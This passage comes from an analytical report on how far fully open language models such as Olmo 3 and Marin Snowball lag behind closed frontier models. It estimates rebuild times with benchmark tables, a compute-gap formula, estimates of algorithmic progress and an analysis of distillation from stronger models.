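**Olmo 3.** Ai2 wrote that Olmo 3 Think 32B had narrowed the gap to Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which implies that it was still behind. Epoch AI's table has no score for Qwen 3 32B, but it gives 139.3 for a much larger model in the same family. The first closed model to score higher than that was o1, released eleven months before Olmo 3. If Olmo 3 scored no higher than 139.3, it was therefore at least eleven months behind closed models. This minimum is fairly solid, because o1 would still be the first to score higher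 even if the larger Qwen model's score were at the top of its confidence interval.

The upper bound on Olmo 3's lag, 19 months, is looser. Olmo 3 was better than its predecessor, OLMo 2 32B, which beat GPT-4o mini in Ai2's tests. Closed models first passed GPT-4o mini's ECI of 127.0 in April 2024, 19 months before Olmo 3. The lag was probably closer to 11 months than to 19, because Olmo 3 reasons at length and should be well above GPT-4o mini.

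**OLMo 2.** When OLMo 2 32B came out, Nathan Lambert of Ai2 estimated that the gap between open and closed systems had narrowed to about 18 months, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 2 32B sets a new standard for true open-source LLMs*. Lags measured on the ECI are very sensitive to small differences in score here, because closed models improved little between March 2023 and April 2024. A model just above GPT-4o mini in March 2025 was at most eleven months behind, counting from the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. But the original GPT-4, from March 2023, scored only 1.2 points less than GPT-4o mini, which is well within the margin of error, and counting from that model makes the lag two years. Lambert's estimate falls between the two.

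These estimates are too rough to show whether fully open models are falling further behind. Fully open developers could do better than Snowball in late 2026. It was trained with about a ninth as much compute as Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model, and it uses only 2 billion weights for each token, partly so that it runs quickly. Measuring its lag behind the whole closed frontier means comparing a small model with some of the largest in the world.

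Even so, fully open models remain far behind open-weight models. If a laboratory withholds its weights today, the first downloadable substitute will almost certainly come from a developer whose training data is private. A fully open substitute would probably follow a year or more later.

### Individual benchmarks

A general index would be a better basis for judging Olmo 3.1 than comparisons between related models. Artificial Analysis has scored Olmo 3.1, but not in a form that allows comparison with earlier models. LLMBase's *ai2 Models* lists an Intelligence Index of 13.9 and Opper's *Olmo 3.1 32B Think* lists 7.1, because the two sites copied different versions of the index. The newest version has no score for the model, and Artificial Analysis notes that no company offers it through a public service.

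Results on single benchmarks are easier to compare, although testers may have used different settings.

| Benchmark | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (December 2025) | Stronger model from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 59.1% | Kimi K2.6 (April): 90.5% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 77.3% | MAI-Thinking-1 (June): 97.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 69.5% | MAI-Thinking-1 (June): 87.7% |

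The score for Kimi K2.6 comes from Keenable's *Ten permissive open-weight models over 30B now report GPQA* (2026), and the scores for MAI-Thinking-1 come from its developer, Microsoft AI (2026). Both models have about a trillion weights, roughly thirty times as many as Olmo.

Olmo does much better against open-weight models of its own size. The original Olmo 3 Think scored 58.1% on GPQA, while four similar-sized models scored between 45.0% and 67.4%, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. Olmo had the highest score of the five on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

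Olmo 3.1 is much weaker at agent tasks. It scored zero on Terminal-Bench Hard, which sets tasks on a computer's command line, and on a test of customer service with software tools. It also scored zero on reasoning over long documents. These results may exaggerate its weakness, because a zero can mean that a model failed to handle a test's format, and Olmo 3 can only take in about 65,000 tokens at once. But the hacking abilities that have led developers to withhold models depend on long chains of actions, so question-and-answer benchmarks probably underestimate the lag for those abilities.

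The lag is harder to estimate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, whose training data is only partly public. Keenable's August list gives the largest, Nemotron 3 Ultra, 71.9% on GPQA, whereas Keenable's *Nine released variants clear all four filters* gives it 87.0%. That 15-point difference is too large for a precise estimate. Either score would put Nemotron well above Olmo 3.1, so a rich company that publishes most of its data can get further than the non-profits have. However, the model has about 550 billion weights, and the unpublished data may have helped.

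### Small budgets or open data?

A fully open model can lag because public data is worse than private data, because its developers have less money, or because they started late. A rich developer who used the same data would share only the first disadvantage.

Public data seems to be a small handicap in pretraining, at least for small and medium-sized models. The Marin team set out in 2024 to match Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a fully open model. According to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026), their base model equalled or beat Meta's on 16 of 19 tests. OLMo 2 32B matched Google's Gemma 3 27B after pretraining and needed a third of the compute of comparable models such as Qwen2.5-32B. Olmo 3 came close to Qwen 3 32B with about a sixth as many tokens.

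Fully open models lose ground in post-training. Gemma 3 was stronger than OLMo 2 after both had been post-trained. Feuer writes that there is very little good public data for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and software rewards its successes. The free software for this stage is also less mature than what the frontier laboratories use. Newer commercial laboratories get around both problems by buying private data sets and hiring engineers to build their own systems. The Marin team chose not to do this, and made more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball while working out what helped.

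Longer training on the same data can also improve post-training. To make Olmo 3.1, Ai2 resumed the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3 Think for another 21 days on 224 chips, with more passes over the same public data set. Scores rose by at least five points on AIME and at least twenty on IFBench, another test of following instructions. Ai2 had therefore stopped training in November 2025 before getting the full benefit of its open data.

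Feuer also adjusted the benchmark rankings for training compute to try to remove the effect of budgets. Snowball then came first among its peers, with an average rank of 5.18 against 8.29 for gpt-oss-20b. If the adjustment is right, Snowball's developers used their compute as well as anyone. But Snowball's lead over the second-best model was not significant, and Feuer calls the science behind the method immature.

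Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025. That is about 200 times the training compute of Marin 535B. Open-weight developers use far less compute than xAI did, and Marin 535B's total is close to that of some of their 2025 models. Epoch AI estimates 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2 and 3.4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3. Marin reached this scale 16 months after Moonshot released Kimi K2 and more than 22 months after DeepSeek released V3.

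Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distilling other companies' models, and it still scored 97% on AIME. Lockwood reports that Microsoft used 8,192 GB200 chips and more than 33 trillion tokens for the base model. By the same rule of thumb, that is almost three times the compute of Marin 535B. Microsoft's data was also private, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its spending from the effect of its data.

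Organisation and staffing also affect how far behind these models are. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert recalls that Ai2 reacted too slowly to reasoning models, although it had already been doing similar work. The institute had hoped to release Olmo 3 in June or July 2025 but released it in November, partly because it got the chance to train a bigger model. Marin had one full-time employee until it joined Open Athena. On most days, one person kept its 32-billion-weight model running, according to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

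The lag of fully open models is a poor estimate of how long a rebuild takes. The Marin team received its 768 chips on 15 July 2026 and finished pretraining less than four months later. Most of Snowball's 22-month lag passed while the team was still learning to train such models, building its software and looking for chips. A better-funded team could now start from the published results of that work.

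### Will fully open models keep up?

When Olmo 3 came out, Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that the future of fully open models depends on competing on performance, and that they can't just replicate models that are six to twelve months old. By the estimates above, even a twelve-month lag would be among the shortest for fully open models.

Marin 535B is the next chance to narrow the gap. If a finished assistant comes out in January 2027, it would have to match the closed frontier of July 2025 to be 18 months behind. The best ECI score at that time was 148.8, for OpenAI's o3-pro. No open-weight model in Epoch AI's table had reached 148.8 by the end of 2025. The best was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, with 145.3, and Epoch AI puts the compute for Qwen3-235B at nearly twice Marin's. If Marin only matched 145.3, it would be about 21 months behind.

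A rebuilt model could do better, because training methods have improved. Snowball's base model beat Marin's 32-billion-weight model from 2025 on the older model's launch tests, with a tenth of the compute. Ai2 found a smaller gain with Olmo Hybrid, an experimental model with a new architecture. It matched the accuracy of Olmo 3 7B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. But closed developers benefit from better methods too, and their models have been improving quickly. Epoch AI calculates that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, up from 6 points a year for models without long reasoning.

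Ai2's own commitment came into question in 2026. Lambert writes that changes were clearly coming after Olmo 3, and that he never got another big post-training project started before he left. By May the institute had an interim chief executive, Peter Clark. In June people publicly disputed whether Ai2 would keep training language models from scratch.

Ai2 has since indicated that it will, for at least one more generation. On 9 October, it wrote that it was already pretraining the next Olmo, a mixture-of-experts model that builds on Olmo Hybrid. It had also just released Olmo-core 3, software for training large models of this kind. Money doesn't seem to be the immediate obstacle. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) describes a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, which began to supply working computers in May.

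A year after Olmo 3.1, Ai2 had not released a larger successor, whereas Olmo 3 came eight months after OLMo 2 32B. Ai2's latest language models, the Olmicro suite released on 30 November, are much smaller than Olmo 3. The five models have between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights and are meant for studying how abilities develop during training. Ai2 has also released coding agents, a web agent and models for robots. These releases are useful to researchers, but they don't reduce the lag.

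Marin has grown from one full-time employee to ten, but it depends on donors for compute. Google lent it chips for the early models, and the foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife Lori paid for the compute behind Marin 535B. Open Athena says that training at this scale is out of reach for most academic laboratories, non-profits and even companies. Without another donation of that size, Marin would find it hard to train a larger model, but its code and data would remain available to anyone who could afford the chips.

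## What sets the time needed to rebuild a withheld model?

To match a withheld model, a team has to learn that the capability is possible, get enough compute, find a recipe that works, complete the main training run and post-train the result. Open data and code mostly shorten the search for a recipe. They don't supply chips, and they help less with post-training.

The total time depends heavily on what a team already has. Laboratories that had chips, experienced staff and a recent base model have matched or nearly matched new closed models in three to six months. Teams without those advantages have taken about two years. Estimates based on compute alone are even longer, but recent cases don't support them.

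### The stages of a rebuild

| Stage | Time it takes | Effect of open data and code |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that the capability is possible | None after a public announcement | None |
| Getting compute | Depends on money and chip supply | A better recipe needs fewer chips |
| Finding a recipe | Months for experienced laboratories, years for new teams | Large saving |
| Main training run | About three or four months | Fewer failures, but a similar running time |
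| Post-training | Weeks to months | Modest saving, because good public data is scarce |

Rebuilding a model starts with realizing that it is worth building. Launching a closed model reveals this even if the weights are withheld, which can save other developers months. When OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build something similar. According to Cottier's 2022 case studies for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, they had not grasped how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve with scale. Cottier estimates that without the published papers, it would have taken another six months for anyone else to find this out, with a 90% range of one to eighteen months.

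Finding a working training recipe uses most of a project's compute. Cottier estimates that the compute for GPT-3 cost $12 million for the final training run and $49 million for the whole project, including trials and failed attempts. For OPT-175B, Meta's later replica, the figures are $1.7 million and $6 million. In both projects, roughly three-quarters of the spending went to work other than the final run. A team that starts from a tested recipe can skip many of those trials.

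A developer rebuilding a withheld model can't skip all the experiments, because methods that work in small models often fail in large ones. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that looked good only at small scale. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can read all the open literature, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

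Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much public corpora and model recipes have improved. They took one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 one cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and updating the recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut compute by a factor of about 44 over six years, which is slightly less than a doubling of efficiency each year.

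Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of what Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model needed, and the balance probably shifts at larger scales. Patel and Han think careful data filtering matters less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also think newer model designs helped mainly by making very large runs possible, because they kept those runs stable and within hardware limits. Open training code may therefore be worth more to someone rebuilding a frontier model than the factor of 3.7 suggests.

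Raw text is cheap compared with compute. Cottier estimates that an unprocessed data set like GPT-3's would have cost about $660,000 to produce, while the compute for a typical project of that kind cost about 31 times as much.

### GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and o1

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. But DeepMind didn't release the weights, and Cottier estimates that it held back the paper for about nine months. Outsiders had to wait until May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, when Meta published OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, and let researchers apply for the weights. EleutherAI had also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by the time of Cottier's study.

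Compute was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3, followed by expertise, and Cottier found that a team could partly make up for a lack of one with more of the other. With about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the skill and hardware to replicate the model. With $10 million, a team could pay for more failed attempts, and about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough. Open-source training software helped later teams, but so did better hardware. The Nvidia chips that Meta used were up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used.

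A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a rival to DeepMind's protein-shape predictor AlphaFold 2, within about seven months of AlphaFold 2's debut. The team knew the general design, but DeepMind didn't publish the exact architecture and training methods until July 2021, on the same day the RoseTTAFold paper appeared. Epoch AI estimates that the team used about half as much compute as DeepMind. RoseTTAFold was a useful substitute, but its predictions were clearly worse, averaging 80.3% against AlphaFold 2's 90.2% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones.

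OpenAI's o1 is the most recent of these precedents and took followers the least time to reproduce. DeepSeek-R1 came out 130 days after o1's preview. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1 used ten times as much. In the same article, Epoch AI's Anson Ho repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the basic method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. That is plausible for a company that already had a strong base model, since o1's main advance was in post-training. But OpenAI had reportedly kept o1 secret for about ten months before the launch, so DeepSeek was more than a year behind the original discovery.

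These cases suggest that the idea itself is rarely the obstacle. Meta needed nearly two years for a model whose basic design OpenAI had published. DeepSeek, which already had the chips, the staff and a suitable base model, needed about four months for a method that OpenAI had tried to hide.

### A formula for the compute gap

A rival with too little compute can wait for training to become cheaper, expand its own supply of compute, or do both. Suppose the withheld model took *W* operations to train, and the rival can currently afford *R*. Better methods and data divide the compute needed by *g* each year, so after *t* years a match costs *W*/*g*ᵗ. If the rival's compute grows by a factor of *s* each year, it will by then have *R* × *s*ᵗ. The wait ends when the two are equal:

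*W*/*g*ᵗ = *R* × *s*ᵗ

Taking logarithms and solving for *t* gives

wait in years = ln(*W*/*R*) / (ln *g* + ln *s*).

The reasoning follows Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They call the falling cost of a fixed level of performance the "access effect" because it lets more groups reach that level. One of their examples is an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of that fall came from cheaper chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar bought doubled about every two years, so a team with a constant dollar budget would have an *s* of about 1.4.

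Training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI guesses that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 455 times as much. The formula gives these waits before a team with Olmo's compute could train a model that matches Grok 4.

| Yearly growth in efficiency (*g*) | Wait if the team's compute stays fixed | Wait if its compute triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.8 years | 3.4 years |
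| 3 | 5.6 years | 2.8 years |
| 10 | 2.7 years | 1.8 years |
| 20 | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |
| 50 | 1.6 years | 1.2 years |

The leading companies roughly triple their compute every year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts yearly growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Marin 535B used 2.3 times as much compute as Olmo 3 did a year earlier.

Choosing Grok 4 as the target also makes the gap look larger than it needs to be. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month after Grok 4 launched. GPT-5 scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used about an eighth as much compute. If the target is GPT-5 and *g* is 3, the wait falls to 3.7 years with fixed compute and 1.9 years with tripling compute.

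### How fast does training get cheaper?

The figure of three for *g* comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered pretraining from 2012 to 2023. Its 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 64. Several other estimates are close to three. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) got about the same number from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about four from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

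Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro. They found that progress shared across the field cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a factor of about 3.5 a year.

Higher estimates mostly come from studies that include post-training or look at catching up. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, separates progress at the frontier from the fall in compute needed to match a capability someone has already reached. A rebuild depends on the second, which can be faster because followers know that the goal is reachable, may know how others got there, and can train on the output of stronger models.

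Scher took models from 2023 to 2025, found the least compute any model had used to reach each score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and fitted a line to the decline over time. The median decline across score levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was close to 60-fold. Scher's own forecast was 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later, with about a tenth of the training compute.

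Commenters on Scher's post raised good objections. Newer developers may train more closely to the tests. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which reduces the compute needed for training but increases the compute needed for each use. The steepest trend depends partly on Grok 3, which used an unusual amount of compute for its ability. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The main critic still thought the result was too high, but agreed that three was too low for catching up.

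Ho reviewed this literature in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess was 10 for all training, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, but Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy". One reason is that most studies assume every developer is equally efficient at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption alone could make Ho's own later estimate up to nine times too high.

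A value of three therefore looks too low for rebuilding a model that already exists. Values of 10 to 20 fit the catch-up evidence better, but nobody has established the number to within a factor of three.

### Checking the formula against real models

The formula can be tested on pairs of models with similar scores and published compute estimates. For these pairs, *R* is the compute the follower used at the end of the wait. *R* already includes any growth in the follower's compute supply, so only *g* affects the prediction.

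| Closed model | Follower | Ratio of compute | Predicted wait if *g* = 3 | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 10 | 2.1 years | 4 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | DeepSeek-R1, updated version (May 2025) | 8 | 1.9 years | 3 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 11 | 2.2 years | Just under 6 months |
| o1 (December 2024) | Marin Snowball (October 2026) | About 330 | 5.3 years | 22 months |

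The predicted time is much too long in every case, most clearly for Kimi K2.5. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and K2.5 scored 148.2 less than six months later. Efficiency alone could explain that only if *g* were about 170.

The scores could explain some of the discrepancy. K2.5 was still slightly behind GPT-5, and may have been further behind on work unlike the tests. But its successor, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6 in April 2026, eight and a half months after GPT-5, which is also far less than 2.2 years. Errors in the compute figures can't explain all of the discrepancy either. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, but even if the true figure were a third as large, the predicted wait would be 1.2 years.

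A better explanation is that *g* is higher than three and that the follower's work began before the closed model's launch. Ho's best guess for *g* is 10, which gives a predicted wait of about 13 months for GPT-5. If OpenAI finished training GPT-5 about seven months before launch, as it had with GPT-4, K2.5 arrived almost 13 months after GPT-5 was finished, which agrees with the prediction. But the gap between training and launch may well have been shorter for GPT-5. Moonshot could also build on the first Kimi K2, which it had released the month before GPT-5.

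The formula also treats all developers as equally efficient, which they are not. Mertens and colleagues found large differences even among models from the same company. After adjusting for release date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. A model trained with a tenth of another's compute could therefore match it without any general progress in between.

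Post-training makes total compute even less informative. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, OpenAI's later reasoning model. After pretraining, the two predicted unseen text about equally well, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI made GPT-5 by expanding post-training on a smaller model than GPT-4.5. A rival with a decent base model could copy this kind of advance without first matching the largest pretraining runs.

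Snowball is the most relevant test for open data and code, and the formula does better on it. The actual wait of 22 months implies a *g* of a little over 20, close to Scher's forecast. This estimate rests on a single model, a rough match in ability and a guess at o1's compute. Still, the contrast with Kimi K2.5 makes sense, because Moonshot was already a close competitor when GPT-5 came out, while the Marin team had far less compute and was still learning to train large models.

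The formula underestimates the wait for followers with plenty of compute. It predicts no wait for a rival with as much compute as the original developer, but a team that starts after the launch still needs about three months for a training run, plus time for experiments and post-training.

### Does copying make up for having less compute?

In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), Ho argues that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't keep up with them. The Chinese and open-weight laboratories had roughly that share. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

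A saving in training compute narrows the gap between developers only if it helps those with less compute more. If everyone adopts a method that halves the compute needed for training, a developer with ten times the compute is still ten times ahead. Ho applies this test to inventing new methods, copying other people's methods and training on stronger models' outputs.

Ho sees no advantage for poorer laboratories in inventing new methods. A shortage of chips pushes them to use compute efficiently, and DeepSeek has found several clever ways to do so. But experiments also need compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for price differences. Google and OpenAI produced the largest advances, including the first reasoning models and the transformer design behind modern language models.

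Ho thinks copying helps followers catch up, but not enough to close the gap. Methods spread when researchers change jobs or gossip, and followers can reconstruct them from public hints, as the teams behind RoseTTAFold and DeepSeek-R1 did. But leaders can copy too, especially from developers who publish everything, and they move ahead during the months followers must spend on a new training run. Ho cites an economic study in which a 10% rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology increased a company's own market value by 2–3%, and doubts that an effect of that size could offset a tenfold gap. Only training on stronger models' outputs seems to clearly favour followers, and Ho guesses that it narrows the gap several-fold without closing it.

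Some methods also save less for a developer with less compute. In experiments that Ho describes, switching from an older type of network to the transformer cut the compute needed 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which summarises those experiments, attributes most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency to innovations that, like this one, save more at larger scale. A small team that copies a frontier recipe exactly may therefore get only part of the benefit. The experiments were tiny by current standards, though, and the researchers had to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude to real models.

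Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5, then five months old, with an eleventh of the training compute. This is compatible with Ho's argument, which concerns the moving frontier and total compute budgets, including experiments. By the time K2.5 came out, OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2, which scored 153.7, more than five points above K2.5.

The results of Mertens and colleagues fit this distinction. They attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to training compute. But in their data, the least compute any major developer needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold between late 2022 and early 2025. More compute kept the leaders ahead, but other developers could still match the leaders' earlier results.

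If the gap in compute is constant, the lag can therefore be constant too, and rather short. Suppose both sides triple their compute every year and the follower always has a tenth as much. The follower then reaches each of the leader's past levels after ln 10 / (ln *g* + ln 3) years. If *g* is 17, the lag is seven months, at the long end of those measured for open-weight models on public tests in 2026. Ho's argument gives a good reason to expect the leaders to stay ahead, but it doesn't imply that any particular withheld model will stay out of reach for long.

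The lag would grow if followers' compute stopped keeping pace, for example under chip export controls. It would also grow if the leaders' private methods improved faster than public ones. There are signs of this. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting unseen text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) thinks this is mostly a one-off, caused by OpenAI fixing its pretraining problems and then applying two years of accumulated research and spare compute all at once. If the faster pace continues and rivals can't copy the methods behind it, waits estimated from past values of *g* will be too short.

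## How much do replicas depend on the outputs of stronger models?

A developer that withholds its weights usually still sells access to the model, and customers can train their own models on its answers. The measured lags therefore come from a period when rivals could learn from closed models' outputs as well as from public data and code.

Fully open models are also trained on stronger models' outputs. Other companies' models generated nearly all the worked examples used to train Olmo 3 to reason. The best available guess is that training on such outputs cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of ability several-fold, which would save a follower roughly three to six months. The follower still needs to do its own reinforcement learning, and the method works less well for very small models.

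### How distillation works

A team that uses distillation collects prompts, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks, and sends them to a strong model, called the teacher. It saves the answers and discards any that software can identify as wrong or incomplete. It then trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

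−[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)],

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing everything before it. Pretraining uses the same calculation on ordinary text.

The word "distillation" originally had a narrower meaning, in which the student model is also trained on the teacher's probabilities for all the tokens the teacher could have produced. Those probabilities carry more information than the text alone, but customers of a closed model generally get only the text.

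Training a model to copy a stronger model's answers takes less compute than reinforcement learning because the model gets a target for every token. In reinforcement learning, the model has to find a good answer by itself and usually gets one score for a whole attempt. When Ai2 trained Olmo 3 with reinforcement learning, it used 20 machines to generate attempts and 8 to train on them, and the 8 spent three-quarters of their time waiting. A model that copies a stronger model's answers can skip much of this search.

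### What a teacher did for small models

To test distillation, DeepSeek trained several smaller open-weight models on 800,000 samples generated with its reasoning model R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Epoch AI's Anson Ho estimates that the samples came to about 4 billion tokens. Alibaba had pretrained Qwen2.5-72B, a larger relative of most of these smaller models, on 18 trillion tokens, about 4,500 times as many.

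| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B with reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
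| GPT-4o (May 2024), for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

The benefit of distillation varied a lot between tests. The smallest student beat GPT-4o on both sets of mathematics problems, but on GPQA, which offers four options per question, it scored only nine points above random guessing. Ho calculates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed by several times on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. Part of this difference may come from the models the students were built on. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists the two smallest students as built on versions of Qwen2.5 for mathematics.

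Size also limits what a student can learn. The largest Qwen student, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on AIME, while the smallest scored 28.9%. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. But more weights don't guarantee a better student. DeepSeek also trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on the same samples, and it scored 70.0%, slightly below the largest Qwen student.

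Of two models with 32 billion weights, the one trained on a stronger model's outputs scored 25.6 percentage points higher on AIME than the one that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. Better methods soon closed about half of that gap. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that by May 2025, a team using a method called VAPO had reached 60.4% from the same base model without a stronger model's outputs.

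### How much compute does distillation save?

Ho's guess of a several-fold saving applies to a broad range of tasks, and Ho calls the evidence patchy. One piece of evidence is that Olmo 3 used a sixth as many training tokens as Qwen 3 32B. Ho treats this saving as an upper limit on the gain from distillation, because Ai2 also improved other parts of the training recipe.

The limit isn't firm, because Qwen 3 may also have been trained on a larger model's outputs. Ai2 attributes the lead of Qwen 3's smaller models on knowledge tests mainly to distillation from Alibaba's largest model. If the 32-billion-weight version was distilled too, the sixfold figure compares two distilled models and could understate the benefit of distillation. Ho also writes that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size, which Ai2 doesn't claim.

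Ho thinks OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on some benchmarks, especially those that need a lot of factual knowledge. An outsider would probably do less well than OpenAI, which had full access to the larger models.

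The formula for the compute gap also converts the compute saved by distillation into time. If distillation divides the compute needed by *d*, it shortens the wait by ln *d* / (ln *g* + ln *s*) years, where *g* and *s* are the factors by which training efficiency and the follower's compute grow each year. The table assumes that the follower's compute triples each year (*s* = 3).

| Compute saved by distillation (*d*) | Time saved if *g* = 3 | Time saved if *g* = 10 | Time saved if *g* = 20 |
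|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 3-fold | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 6-fold | 10 months | 6 months | 5 months |

In the two right-hand columns, which fit the evidence on catching up better, a teacher that gives a three- to sixfold saving is worth three to six months. The true figure could be higher, because estimates of *g* between 10 and 20 come partly from models that had probably already used distillation, and *g* would be lower without teachers.

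### Whose answers are in Olmo 3's training data?

Because the Olmo 3 release includes the data, anyone can trace which models helped to make it. The table covers the 32-billion-weight Think model.

| Stage | Amount | Where the material came from |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 5.5 trillion tokens | Mostly web pages, scientific papers and code |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | More than half written or rewritten by models, including Qwen3, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini |
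| Worked examples | 2.25 million | About 78% from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and 12% from DeepSeek-R1; most of the rest from public collections of model-written answers |
| Preference pairs | 200,000 | Better answers from Qwen3 32B, worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | Olmo's own attempts, marked by software or by Qwen3 32B |

Midtraining is a short extra stage in which the developer trains the base model on especially useful text. Ai2 labels about 58% of the tokens in this stage synthetic, though that includes 5% from Flan, a collection made by putting existing test questions into templates. The synthetic text includes human writing that a model tidied up and step-by-step reasoning that a model wrote from scratch. In a test, adding the reasoning and instruction data raised the base model's mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7 before any post-training.

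The next stage relied on teachers even more. QwQ-32B wrote the answers for most of the mathematics, science and programming examples, up to 16 per problem. DeepSeek-R1 wrote those for chat, safety and several other areas. Both are open-weight models. For the Instruct version of Olmo 3, which answers without lengthy reasoning, Ai2 also recorded GPT-5 searching the web. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by late November these records were in a public training set.

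Olmo 3 is therefore only partly independent. Other teams can repeat its training, but the published data exists because companies had already built strong reasoning models, most of them with private data. Repeating the run would show that Ai2's recipe works, but not that a team could reach the same level without those companies' models.

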